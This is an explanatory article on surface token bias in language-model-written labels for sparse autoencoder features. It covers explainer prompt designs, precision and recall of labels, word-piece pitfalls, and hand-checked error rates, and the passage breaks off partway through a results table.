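# Surface token bias in language-model explanations of network features

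## What a feature label claims and how a token label can be wrong

Surface token bias is an error in automated interpretability, the practice of using one language model to write short descriptions of the internal parts of another. These parts are mostly features, the network's thousands or millions of detectors, each of which responds at certain places in a text and stays at zero elsewhere. A description makes this error when it names the word on which a feature responds, but the feature depends on something around that word, such as the word before it, its grammatical role or the subject of the passage. The reverse error also occurs, because some features respond to one string of letters wherever it appears, but their descriptions name an idea.

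Researchers depend on these descriptions, usually called labels, because there are too many features to inspect one at a time. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of features from the Gemma 2 models, has more than 30 million. Someone looking for features involved in deception, for example, will probably start by searching the labels, and a wrong label can make them miss a relevant feature or select an irrelevant one.

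### Tokens, activations and features

A language model takes in text as tokens. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark, and it may include a leading space. Spaces and capital letters matter, so "she", " she" and "She" are three different tokens. Characters outside the Latin alphabet often take more than one token. For example, the model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) receives the Arabic letter ث as two tokens.

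At every token, each layer of the model computes a list of numbers called activations. The list has 3,584 entries in Gemma 2 9B, which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use in *DECODE*, a visual tool for finding bad labels. The activations depend on the current token and on everything before it, because the layers carry information forward from earlier in the text. The activations at "stop" therefore differ between "don't stop" and "bus stop". Part of the activations also encodes the current token itself, and *Tokenized SAEs infusing per token biases*, a post on how feature detectors learn, found that this part is still prominent in a model as large as Gemma 2B. A detector can respond to the token or to the text before it, and whether a token label is right depends on which.

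The obvious detectors to study are the network's own neurons, the individual units that do the computing within a layer. They turn out to be awkward objects, since many respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the small model of Bricken and colleagues responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few features from a much larger stock. For feature number i the SAE computes

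fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where x is the list of activations at one token, wᵢ is a list of weights of the same length and bᵢ is a constant. The dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. If the total is negative, the feature stays at zero. If it is positive, the feature fires, and the number gives its strength. A decoding step then rebuilds x by adding up the active features, each of which contributes a fixed direction in proportion to its strength. As Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, set out, training rewards the SAE for rebuilding x closely and penalises it for using many features to do so. The SAE that Kim and colleagues examined has 16,384 features, and in a typical SAE fewer than 1% fire on any one input.

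This training doesn't specify what each feature should represent, so a trained feature comes without a name. Researchers have only a record of where it fires. One feature in Gemma Scope fires on "hot" in "hot cakes", on "Croesus" in "rich like Croesus", on "socks" in "knock their socks off" and on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head". Google DeepMind describe it as "apparently" related to idioms. The four words are the firing tokens, the tokens on which the feature's activation is high, and they have nothing in common except that each appears in an idiom.

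### Writing and grading a label

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method that later work on SAEs adopted, using GPT-4 to label the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent version of the pipeline. It runs the model under study over 10 million tokens of text and records where every feature fires. For each feature, it then picks 40 passages of 32 tokens, puts delimiters around the firing tokens, lists how strongly the feature fires on each, and asks a second language model, the explainer (here Llama 3.1 70B), for a short description of what the examples have in common. That description is the label. The pipeline costs about $200 per million features.

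The third step is grading the label. Another model, the scorer, receives the label and some passages and predicts where the feature fires, without seeing where it actually fired. Bills and colleagues had the scorer predict the activation strength at every token, and graded the label by the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. Paulo and colleagues prefer tasks that take less compute, in which the scorer only has to identify which passages activate the feature (detection) or which passages have the delimiters around the right tokens (fuzzing).

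Language models can do all of this without human involvement, and there is no answer key. Kim and colleagues call the arrangement self-referential because language models both produce the labels and judge them. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), an examination of Anthropic's interpretability claims, reports that the company's researchers, who have labelled their own models' features this way, proposed treating the results only as hypotheses about what a feature might correspond to.

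### The label as a rule with precision and recall

To be a hypothesis, a feature label must make a claim that could turn out false. The label is usually taken to claim that the feature fires where the label applies and nowhere else. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) give the strictest version in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, where a neuron activates on all and only the strings that refer to the concept in the label. Paulo and colleagues likewise hold that a label should work as a binary classifier that separates activating from non-activating text.

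A rule of this kind can fail in two ways, which are measured by two fractions, precision and recall. Precision is how often the feature fires where the label applies. Recall is how often the label applies where the feature fires. A label can score high on one and low on the other.

A feature from Bricken and colleagues shows how a label's recall and precision can differ in practice. By their estimate, text in Arabic script makes up 0.13% of their training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature fires. The label "Arabic script" thus has a recall of 0.81 (0.98 counting only strong activations). The label loses precision because it leads a reader to expect the feature to fire on all Arabic script. The feature often does not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and when a character takes two tokens, it typically fires only on the last. Other features in the same SAE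 fire on the tokens it misses.

The standard example of a faulty token label comes from OpenAI. While working with Bills and colleagues, Leo Gao found a neuron that fired at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop", and noticed that the labels his team was getting were too broad. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) later used the case to explain what can go wrong with SAE features. A 2024 write-up of labelling software by the research group EleutherAI retold it as a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", a version that is convenient for calculations.

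Suppose a body of text contains "stop" 1,000 times, 40 of them after "don't" or "won't" (25 after "don't"), and the feature fires 40 times.

| Label | Places where it applies | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word "stop" | 1,000 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 25 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The top row is the simplest case of surface token bias. Every firing token is "stop", so the label matches every passage on a list of activating passages. The label is wrong about the 960 other occurrences of "stop", where the feature doesn't fire, but those aren't on the list. A grading method that mostly rewards recall misses the same error, and Gao and colleagues report that a label covering every "stop" earned a high score under the 2023 method. They expect the problem to get worse as SAEs grow, because features in larger SAEs fire more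 rarely and on more specific things.

### Four combinations of feature and label

A label that names a token can be a good label, because some features are token-driven, meaning that the identity of the current token largely determines whether they fire. Other features are context-dependent, and fire on a token in one passage but not on the same token in another. A token label names the firing token, or a list of firing tokens, and states no condition on the context. An abstract label, in the broad sense used here, names a meaning or states a condition on the surrounding text.

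| | Token label, e.g. "the word stop" | Abstract label, e.g. "refusing to stop, or urging others not to" |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven feature: fires on every "stop" | Correct | Error: an idea attributed to a token detector |
| Context-dependent feature: fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" | Error: surface token bias | Correct, provided it names the right condition |

The proviso in the last cell matters because an abstract label can be about the wrong thing. The rows also don't cover every possibility. For example, a feature could fire weakly on every "stop" and strongly after "don't", in which case each label would be partly right.

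Kim and colleagues name two categories close to the two errors in the table. "Missed Context" covers labels that leave out a shared topic, domain or tone. "Missed Syntax" covers labels that leave out a shared surface pattern, such as a common word fragment or ending. Both categories describe what a label omits, so they are somewhat broader than the errors in the table, because a label can miss the context without naming any token.

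A pair of labels from Paulo and colleagues illustrates the top right-hand cell. When the explainer was given the passages that activated one feature most strongly, it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When it was given a sample from across the feature's whole range, its label also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the last with a note about the television show. The second label scored better. "Buffer" and "Buffy" share their first four letters but no meaning, which suggests that the feature largely follows the letters and that the first label overstated how conceptual it is.

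Token-driven features are common enough that it is often reasonable to presume a token label is correct. EleutherAI searched a sample of 1,000 GPT-2 features for ones that keep firing on their token even among random words, and found a substantial share of them in the early layers. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an analysis of 3.5 million features in five models, reports that features tied to one vocabulary item and its variants concentrate in the first layer. *Tokenized SAEs infusing per token biases* describes such features as a significant portion of those in public SAEs, and attributes them to the training data, where short local patterns are far more common than any particular wider context. A label like "the word stop" is correct for such a feature, and a broader label would be wrong.

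Nobody can therefore diagnose the bias from a label's wording alone. Neuronpedia, a public website with pages for many features, labels one in a Gemma 2B model "the word 'stop' in various contexts". That label may repeat the mistake made with Gao's neuron, or it may be accurate. The site labels a GPT-2 feature "commands or phrases that urge cessation or stopping an action", which could also be accurate, or the feature could just detect a few verbs. Sometimes the site shows two automatic labels for the same feature. One feature in Gemma 2 27B has both "closing punctuation" and a sentence about semicolons that end statements in computer code. If the feature also fires on full stops in ordinary prose, the sentence about code is too narrow. If it fires only in code, "closing punctuation" is too broad because it omits that condition. Choosing between the labels requires checking how the feature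 behaves on both kinds of text.

### What a token label can leave out

The "stop" feature depends on the preceding word, which is perhaps the simplest thing for a token label to miss. The problem is familiar enough that people now warn explainers about it in their prompts. The explainer prompt in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes the statement that "the preceding tokens often provide crucial information" and an instruction to look beyond the marked words.

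A token label can also fail to specify which sense of a word the feature responds to. In the instructions for their scorer, Paulo and colleagues include a sample label about positions in American football, specifically the tight end. The marked words in the accompanying passages include "end", "tackle" and "guard". A token label that listed these words would apply equally to the end of a film or a security guard.

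When a feature responds to a topic, the same string can be part of that topic in one kind of document and unrelated to it in another. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that fires on DNA sequences written in capital letters. The token "CAT" can occur in such a sequence, but it can also occur in text that has nothing to do with genetics, so the team always looked at two or more tokens together to judge whether a text was DNA.

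Grammatical role is harder to see from a list of words. A feature in the Paulo and colleagues collection has the label "A pronoun that signals the start of a quotation or dialogue". Their example sentence opens a quotation with "I" and has "she" a few words later, in the middle of the quoted speech. A label that listed pronouns would cover both words, but only "I" signals the start of the quotation.

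In all of these cases the token label has the right words but lacks a condition, so it keeps its recall and loses precision. Token labels fail differently when a feature depends on position. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that fires on every token that follows a punctuation mark. A token label for it could only list the words that happened to come next in the sampled passages. On new text, that list would miss most of the places where the feature fires and apply to many where it does not. The idiom feature poses the same difficulty, since a list such as "hot, Croesus, socks, nail" does not help predict the next idiom. Hoang and colleagues call features "pointer-like" if they support an operation, such as copying, on whatever material the prompt supplies. There is no reason to expect such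 a feature to have a stable set of firing tokens, and if it has none, no token label for it can be right.

Finally, a token label can miss a feature's effect on what the model writes next. Some features are easiest to describe by that effect. EleutherAI examined one in Pythia that fires on assorted function words and punctuation marks. The explainer's first label described those tokens, and it found no pattern in the words before them. When the team gave it a list of tokens that the feature makes more likely, such as " her", " she" and " herself", it revised the label to include female pronouns. A label based only on the firing tokens would have been accurate about the sampled passages but would have missed that the feature promotes these pronouns. Paulo and colleagues call these output features and describe a similar one in Gemma 2 9B that promotes words related to reputation. It fires where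 such a word is likely to come next, but describing that input pattern would require explaining how the model predicts the word. The feature's label has a detection score of 0.6, while random labels get about 0.5.

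## What the explainer is shown: peak examples, highlighted tokens and word pieces

An explainer writes each label from its prompt alone, without access to the model whose features it describes, so surface token bias may come from the prompt. This section covers three designs: the 2023 prompt of Bills and colleagues, EleutherAI's Delphi (the software behind the pipeline of Paulo and colleagues), and the explainers that Neuronpedia runs on its site.

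### Three prompt designs

In 2023, OpenAI's team collected activations on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens, about 3.8 million tokens. For each neuron, they kept the five excerpts with the highest single activations. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the prompt that GPT-4 then received. It lists one token per line, followed by a tab and the activation on that token. For the "don't stop" neuron, the line for "stop" would end in a high number, and most lines around it would end in a zero. The explainer gets a value for every token, but it has to read the passage down a column, and the format takes about four times as many tokens as the plain text.

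Delphi keeps the passage in one piece and puts double angle brackets around the tokens that fire, with one pair for each run of consecutive tokens. EleutherAI included an optional threshold that limits the brackets to tokens above a chosen fraction of the passage's peak activation, and used 70% in one of its own studies. In the instructions, which Paulo and colleagues print in full, the bracketed tokens are called "special words" and the activation is described as a measure of how important each token is. The explainer is asked for a concise description of what the examples share and discouraged from listing tokens: "Don't focus on giving examples of important tokens". The worked example has three passages with idioms in brackets, such as "over the moon", and the label "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

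Neuronpedia's explainers have changed over time. *oai_token-act-pair* reuses the 2023 prompt. *np_token-act-pair-logits*, from May 2025, adds the tokens the feature makes more likely and an instruction to leave out padding such as "phrases related to". *np_max-act-logits*, an attempt to replicate an Anthropic method, cuts each passage to 24 tokens around the peak and also gives the peak token separately. *np_acts-logits-general* has the same settings but fewer instructions, and its developers recommend it for stronger explainer models.

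In one output of this last explainer, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's working notes on a feature in layer 5 of Gemma 3 27B ended up on the site in place of a label. The notes repeat the fields of the prompt, which are the peak tokens, the tokens directly after them, the tokens that the feature promotes, and the passages. They also repeat the prompt's rules that the label should be specific, have 3 to 20 words, and not list tokens or use a phrase like "words related to".

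| | Bills and colleagues | Delphi | Neuronpedia, general explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | The 5 with the highest activations | 40, from the top or from the whole range | Passages with the highest activations |
| Window | 64 tokens | 32 tokens | 24 tokens around the peak |
| Firing tokens | Activation beside every token | Double angle brackets, activations listed afterwards | Separate list of peak tokens |
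| Further evidence | None | None by default | Tokens after the peak, ten promoted tokens |

This explainer gets a separate list of the tokens that follow the peak. The notes mention no such list for the tokens before it, so the explainer has to find those in the passages. Of the surrounding tokens, only the preceding ones can affect whether the feature fires. The explainer labeled two other features in the same layer "'one' followed by common words" and "closing parenthesis followed by character". Both labels include a condition on the text after the firing token. That condition can't make the feature fire, though it may hold when the feature fires if the model is already predicting what comes next.

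### Why such prompts may favour token labels

When Delphi is run on the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", every passage has "stop" in brackets, with one of those two words just before it, unbracketed. To write the right label, the explainer has to detect that the unbracketed words recur too, and choose a longer description over a shorter one that already fits every passage. This shouldn't be very hard here, because the condition is next to the bracketed word and takes only two forms. It gets harder when the condition is a topic or a tone, which can be expressed in many ways, because the bracketed word then stays the same from passage to passage while the wording of the relevant context changes.

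Repetition of this kind is common. Parkhamchuk and Payne measured it for 27 features of Gemma 2 2B in autumn 2025, as part of a study of Delphi's labels under the SPAR research programme. For 17 of the features, a single token accounted for at least a fifth of the total activation, and for five, at least half. Some of these features are presumably token-driven, but a context-dependent feature that usually fires on one token produces a very similar set of passages.

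The condition that makes a feature fire can also lie outside the window. In Delphi, the firing token can be anywhere in the 32-token passage, so some passages include very little of the text before it. Paulo and colleagues expect their pipeline to do poorly at describing features that depend on longer contexts, and they leave these for future work. One of their side results suggests that such features exist. When they ran Gemma 2 9B on 256-token stretches of text, about 15% of the features in a large SAE never fired, compared with 5% at 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE. But the choice of text also mattered, since only 1% never fired at 256 tokens on documents closer to the SAE's training data.

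Finally, these prompts contain only activating passages, so they leave out passages where "stop" appears without activating the feature, which would rule out the token label. An activating passage can provide a little of this evidence by accident. If it contains the same word twice and only one occurrence has brackets, the other shows that the word alone doesn't activate the feature. This probably happens often with commas and articles, but a passage of 32 tokens will seldom repeat a word like "stop".

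Researchers have tested several of these steps, mostly by checking whether changing the prompt raises the label's score. Lee and colleagues compared the 2023 format with four alternatives. One kept the text intact and put square brackets around the strongly firing tokens. Another, called Summary, left the text unmarked and listed those tokens at the end. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average correlation between predicted and actual activations rose from 0.172 with the old format to 0.189 with brackets and 0.212 with Summary. Five of the researchers also rated labels from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them, and Summary got 4.3 against 3.5 for the old format. With GPT-4, however, the differences in correlation and ratings were not statistically significant.

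The way a prompt marks the firing tokens can matter a good deal with a weak explainer and much less with a strong one. The most successful format copied the firing tokens into a separate list. The list may have helped the explainer find the real pattern, or it may have led to more token labels that the scoring method then rewarded. Lee and colleagues didn't count token labels, so their results fit both possibilities.

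Paulo and colleagues also found small effects. Removing the activation values from the prompt lowered the median detection score from 0.74 to 0.73, and changing the length of the passages made no significant difference. An average over several hundred features can hide a minority that depend on distant text, so the passages may still be too short for some features.

There is more evidence that counterexamples help. OpenAI's summary of the work by Bills and colleagues reports that scores rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and then revised its label based on the neuron's activations on them. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) argues that automatic labels tend to be too broad, and finds that non-activating sentences similar to the activating ones are more effective at exposing wrong labels. Neither result shows how many of the corrected labels had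 named a token. A direct test would keep the passages fixed, change only the marks or only the counterexamples, and count the labels that name a token. Without such a test, the idea that the layout of the prompts biases explainers towards tokens is a plausible inference.

The prompts partly counteract the pull toward surface tokens. Delphi's instructions discourage token lists, and its worked example describes very different phrases in abstract terms. The general explainer on Neuronpedia also has a rule against listing tokens. An explainer can get beyond the marked words when the passages make the connection easy to recognise. In another set of working notes on Neuronpedia, an explainer started with a list of peak tokens and following tokens, then produced the explanation that the feature fires at the start of famous titles, such as *The Silence of the Lambs*.

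Delphi also has an optional version in which the explainer reasons step by step. One step is to look for patterns in the words around the marked ones, but the worked example for this step reads "No interesting patterns". For the Pythia feature described earlier, which promotes female pronouns, EleutherAI's explainer used the same three words about the preceding tokens. It may have checked and found nothing, or it may have copied the example. Overall, EleutherAI found that step-by-step reasoning made labels vaguer because the explainer focused on irrelevant information.

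### Peak passages and the rest of the range

A feature's strongest activations are a small and unusual part of its behaviour. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that activations below the top level make up more than 98% of the total, and that they look different from the strongest ones and are much noisier. A label based on the peaks can therefore leave out most of what the feature does. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, which examined public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, reports an extreme case in which a feature labelled as mentions of climate change and its impacts fires on more than 96% of all tokens. The label may describe the passages where the feature fires most strongly, but it is useless for predicting where the feature fires.

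Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from a feature's highest-activating passages with labels written from passages across its whole activation range. They scored every label on activating passages from all ten levels of strength and on passages where the feature was inactive. The labels from the highest-activating passages scored lower on average. They were better at ruling out passages where the feature was inactive but missed many weaker activations, while the other labels covered more of the range. EleutherAI had also found that the highest-activating passages led to overly narrow labels for GPT-2 features.

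If peak passages were the main source of labels such as "the word 'stop'", we would expect them to produce labels that are too broad, but in these measurements they produced narrow ones. The measurements can't settle whether peak passages are the main source, because the silent passages were sampled at random and, as Paulo and colleagues point out, a random passage is unlikely to contain the token in question. A label that names a token would therefore pass this test even if the feature did not activate on most occurrences of the token.

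The effect of sampling is clearer in individual cases. For the "buffer" feature described earlier, the label written from passages across the full activation range scored 0.93 in detection, while the label written from peak passages scored 0.74.

A second feature showed the opposite result. The explainer wrote a label about food and events with food, including leftovers, from the peak passages, and it scored 0.89. It wrote a label about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity from the whole range, and this scored 0.54 in detection, hardly better than chance. The wider sample seems to have drawn the explainer to common function words instead of the topic. In both cases the peak passages led to the more conceptual label, which was too narrow for one feature and about right for the other. So we can't assume that peak sampling always favours tokens or that wider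 sampling always corrects the label.

### Labels from a list of tokens alone

Some researchers name a feature from the tokens on which it fires most strongly, without looking at passages. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) did this for two features that distinguish high-reward from low-reward reasoning by a language model. They ran an SAE on layer 22 of Llama 3.1 8B over the tokens of 50 examples, averaged each feature's strongest activations by token, and read the resulting lists themselves instead of using an explainer model.

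The list for one feature included "matrix", "rows", "theta", "(x" and digits, and they called it a symbolic-mathematics feature. The list for the other included "think", "values", "formula", "remember" and "must", along with common function words. They linked that feature to procedural and evaluative language but called this reading only suggestive.

A reader cannot tell from such a list whether a feature depends on context. The mathematical feature might fire on "matrix" only inside a calculation, or on every "matrix", including in a film title. The choice of texts makes this worse, because most of the solutions in the study end in a boxed answer of the kind used for mathematics problems. In such a collection, a detector for digits and a detector for mathematical reasoning will have similar lists.

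The method doesn't necessarily produce token labels, though. Both names in this study are abstract, because people who see a set of related words tend to look for the idea that connects them. If the feature detects only those particular words, an abstract name is the reverse error. The list doesn't contain the evidence to tell whether the feature responds to the idea or to the words.

### Pieces of words

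A token list is also hard to read because many of its entries aren't words. In Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's working notes on Neuronpedia, "locked" appears four times among the ten peak tokens. In the passages, this token is the second half of "Unlocked", but the list omits the prefix that reverses its meaning. The explainer still treated it as the adjective "locked", grouped it with words for states and conditions, and considered whether "locked must" declares a requirement.

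Features that respond to a whole word or name often have to fire on its last piece, because the model doesn't have the complete word until then. A feature for a particular surname may therefore fire on an ending that other names share. If surface token bias leads the explainer to focus on the highlighted piece and ignore the rest of the word, it will describe a suffix, and the label will be wrong about all the other words with that ending.

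Surface token bias is hard to recognise because some features do detect word parts. A layer-5 feature of Gemma 3 27B has the label "theologian, -ologist, -ological", and its sample passage contains "Theologian". The feature may respond to those endings, or to people and fields of study whose names happen to have them. Another feature in the same layer is labelled with five words, from "Shakiness" to "Shakira", which share their first four letters and nothing else obvious. That feature probably detects the opening letters, and a list of words is a clumsy but reasonable way to describe it.

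Word pieces don't always mislead explainers. One passage on Neuronpedia splits the surname "Epperson" into "Epp" and "erson", but Claude 3.5 Sonnet still labelled the feature as names of people, particularly surnames. But for a GPT-2 feature whose passage splits "Ocasio" into "O", "c" and "asio", the same explainer's label was words or names beginning with "Oc", or with "O" and another consonant. That label describes spelling and doesn't specify whether the feature has anything to do with names.

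The first piece of a word can also mislead the explainer. Neuronpedia has a GPT-2-style token feature labelled "the name 'Max' specifically, especially with a high activation value". The tokens it promotes most strongly are "imus", "imil" and "imize", which would complete words like "Maximus", "Maximilian" and "Maximize". It also promotes " Payne", as in the video game *Max Payne*. The feature may well fire on "Max" at the start of longer words as well as on the name. The phrase "high activation value" in the label describes the numbers in the explainer's prompt rather than the text. A similar feature on Neuronpedia is labelled as mentions of the name "with varying degrees of intensity", which also seems to describe those numbers.

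Marks inside a word can also make it harder for the explainer to recognize. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports that every feature it checked that responds to "cappuccino" fires only on the piece "app". In Delphi's format, brackets would then separate "app" from the letters on either side, and an explainer with its own tokenizer would split the marked word into different tokens than an ordinary "cappuccino". A capable explainer can probably still recognize the word, especially if the rest of the passage is about coffee. None of the prompt trials described here measured how often explainers fail to do so.

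### Spaces, line breaks and other scripts

Some firing tokens are difficult to see. Delphi's brackets include a token's leading space, so "tackle" with and without the space differ only by a small gap after the opening bracket. A feature that fires only on the version with the space may respond to the start of a word, but the explainer has to infer this from the gap. The lists of Nagilla and colleagues come from a tokenizer that writes the space as a special prefix symbol, which is easier to see, but a reader has to know the convention to understand it.

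Line breaks cause similar problems, although an explainer can take them into account. For example, a GPT-2 feature on Neuronpedia is labeled "question marks followed by line breaks in interview-style text". Delphi's label for a Gemma 2 2B feature gave an exhaustive list of tokens but missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks. Parkhamchuk and Payne found the pattern with an agent, a language model that could run its own tests on the feature.

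The token that marks the start of a text has no ordinary context before it and can cause very large activations. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* lists a layer-1 feature labelled "occurrences of the word 'this'" whose highest activation, 245, occurs only on the start token. A layer-20 feature labelled "monetary values and financial information" reaches 156 there. Neither label mentions the start token, although both features activate most strongly on it. The financial label is still at least partly right, because the model's output moved towards that subject when the experimenters amplified the feature.

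Whether the explainer is shown such activations depends on the pipeline. Paulo and colleagues discard those on the start token for Gemma, after hearing that the SAEs had not been trained on them. For one Gemma 2B feature on Neuronpedia, the passage includes the start token between two car advertisements, and the explainer labelled the feature "the beginning of a new text or document". If it had looked only at the words on either side, it might have written a label about cars.

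A tokenizer can split a single character in a non-Latin script, such as the Arabic ث, into two tokens, neither of which is printable on its own. If a feature fires only on the second token, the prompt can't mark that token readably, and the text doesn't show the explainer where the feature fires. Larger fragments are printable but may still lose their meaning. Six of the ten promoted tokens in the Gemini notes on Neuronpedia are short strings of Arabic letters. The explainer described the non-English tokens as mostly word parts that might be misleading to focus on, and went back to the English words.

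### Coffee and coffins

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* takes its title from a feature in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. OpenAI's o4-mini had labelled the feature "references to coffee". On a test text about coffee shops and funerals, it fired on both "coffee" and "coffin". The experimenters then had the model continue a sentence about five people at a funeral who "lowered the". With the feature suppressed, the model continued with "casket" instead of "coffin".

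A feature in layer 18 showed a similar pattern. It was labelled as the word "Morocco" and its variations, but it also responded to words such as "morsel" and "morals". Amplifying it filled a story about the start of the day with the word "morning", and the story never mentioned Morocco. The paper concludes that the two features appear to represent the tokens "coff" and "mor" rather than coffee and Morocco.

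This is the reverse of surface token bias, since an abstract label was given to a feature that follows the form of words. The case is also weaker evidence about word pieces than the title suggests. A shared token could be the explanation only if Llama's tokenizer cut both "coffee" and "coffin" after "coff". Tokenizers often keep a frequent word like " coffee" whole, and the two words would then share letters but no token. The Morocco feature raises more doubt because it also fired on tokens that merely contain "or", which a single token "mor" can't explain.

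The feature may instead respond to several tokens with similar spelling, as the "buffer" feature seems to. The paper leaves the cause open, listing three possible sources of such failures: a feature that combines several human concepts, a wrong automatic label or a failed intervention. Suppressing the feature can't distinguish a shared token from shared letters, because it would make "coffin" less likely in either case. A more informative test would be to print how the tokenizer splits each word and then check whether the feature activates on "coffer", "scoff" and other words with the same letters.

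The label may simply reflect which passages the explainer was shown. People write about coffee far more than about coffins, so a handful of strong passages could easily all be about coffee and give the explainer no evidence of anything else. The paper's list of coffee features offers some support for this. One feature in layer 1 is labeled "words and phrases related to coffee and coffins", presumably because the explainer's passages contained both words.

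### When the explainer misses the spelling

Even with suitable passages, an explainer can overlook a pattern in the letters. Claude Haiku 4.5, run through Delphi, labelled feature 36 of an SAE on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B "short substrings". Parkhamchuk and Payne examined the feature by hand and found that it fires on tokens that end in "u". They attribute the mistake to current models' difficulty in recognising character patterns from a handful of examples.

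The explainer has difficulty noticing shared spelling because it also reads text as tokens. Their letters aren't separate items in its input, so it has to rely on what it learned about spelling in training. A person can scan the last letters in a column of fragments, but for the explainer, two fragments that end in "u" may have no more in common than any other two.

The Gemini notes on Neuronpedia contain a small example of the same weakness. One of the peak tokens was "alan", in a passage about Arabic greetings. The explainer wrongly attributed the piece to "Ahlan" and classified it as part of a greeting. "Ahlan" doesn't contain the string "alan". The only word in the quoted passage that does is "mu'addalan", which the passage gives as an example of a mistake.

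Explainers can spot some spelling patterns, as the labels for "Oc", "buff" and the "Shak" words show. Those patterns are at least two letters long and come at the beginning of a word, which may make them easier to recognise than a single final letter. The label for feature 36, "short substrings", names neither an abstract idea nor a token. It may be true of every passage in the prompt, but it also applies to a very large number of tokens on which the feature never fires, so it has the same low precision as "the word 'stop'". The explainer of the "stop" feature makes too little use of the context, whereas the explainer of feature 36 misses a pattern that is entirely in the marked tokens.

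## What people find when they check labels by hand

A few researchers have checked automatic labels by reading them against the passages where the features fire. Their categories only partly correspond to surface token bias, because none of them set out to count it. They still found cases of it, and at least as many cases where a label left out a pattern in the words themselves.

### Fifty labels for Gemma 2 2B

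Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of a Gemma Scope SAE on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Features in such an SAE are numbered arbitrarily, so the first 50 should be about as good as a random sample. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote the labels, and each feature also got a human-written label for comparison.

To pass, a label had to account for most of the feature's activations, fit into one or two short sentences, stay accurate on edge cases and weaker activations, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the model's output. Nineteen of the 50 labels (38%) failed at least one of these criteria. With a sample of 50, the rate for the whole SAE could plausibly be from 26% to 52%.

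| Reason for failure | Labels | Relation to surface token bias |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Includes token labels that lack a condition, but also labels with the opposite fault |
| Output feature described by its input | 7 | The label may name tokens, but the main omission is the feature's effect |
| Factually wrong | 2 | One of the two names a word instead of a subject |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | At least one is a long list of tokens |

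Of the two factually wrong labels, the one for feature 6 names a word. Delphi attributed the activations to the preposition "on", but the feature responds to nouns related to television. The mistake is understandable because "on" comes directly before such nouns in phrases like "on television" and "on TV", and it probably appeared in many of the passages. If the feature fires on "on" in these phrases, this is surface token bias in the strict sense. If it fires only on the nouns, the explainer picked a neighbouring word that Delphi hadn't put in brackets. Either way, the label names a very common word and leaves out the subject that would let a reader predict where the feature fires. The other factually wrong label, for feature 36, doesn't mention that the tokens end in "u".

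Some token labels are probably in the other groups. Delphi's 89-word label for feature 44 lists days of the week and pieces of time ranges, and Parkhamchuk and Payne classed it as impractical to read. They think the feature detects temporal information in formal event announcements. If so, the label is also too broad, because it applies to "Monday" in a diary or a novel. The labels with the wrong breadth include the token list for feature 20, which missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks.

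These cases give a rough estimate of how common the bias is. Three of the 50 features (6, 20 and 44), or 6%, have labels that name tokens even though the features seem to depend on something more. If every label in the first and last groups of the table were also a token label, the total would be 11, or 22%. That total excludes the seven output features, whose labels could also name tokens. Delphi's label for feature 11, for example, describes the text where the feature fires, while the human label describes the feature as anticipating words related to applications.

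The 38% estimate depends on the judgment of two researchers, who wrote the criteria themselves. Some of the criteria go beyond accuracy, so a true label can fail for being too long. The 38% is therefore the share of labels these researchers would want to rewrite, and probably fewer would mislead a reader about where the feature fires.

### Three experts and 16,384 features

Kim and colleagues wanted to diagnose all 16,384 features in an SAE on layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, too many to read by hand. They collected three labels for each feature, written by Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Three researchers with interpretability experience each spent about two hours judging features in DECODE. A classifier learned from each expert's judgments and categorized the rest.

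Two of the five categories are the explainer mistakes introduced earlier, "Missed Syntax" (an overlooked surface pattern) and "Missed Context" (an overlooked topic, domain or tone). "Noisy Activation" is for features whose passages have no coherent pattern, and "Incoherent Splitting" is for pairs of features that divide one concept at an arbitrary point. The remaining features are "Well-Explained". The table gives each expert's total for each category after the classifier finished, with the number of features the expert placed there by hand in parentheses.

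| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | 8,403 (41) | 7,567 (40) | 7,319 (61) |
| Noisy Activation | 7,123 (16) | 7,369 (20) | 7,613 (25) |
| Missed Syntax | 70 (3) | 1,187 (6) | 820 (4) |
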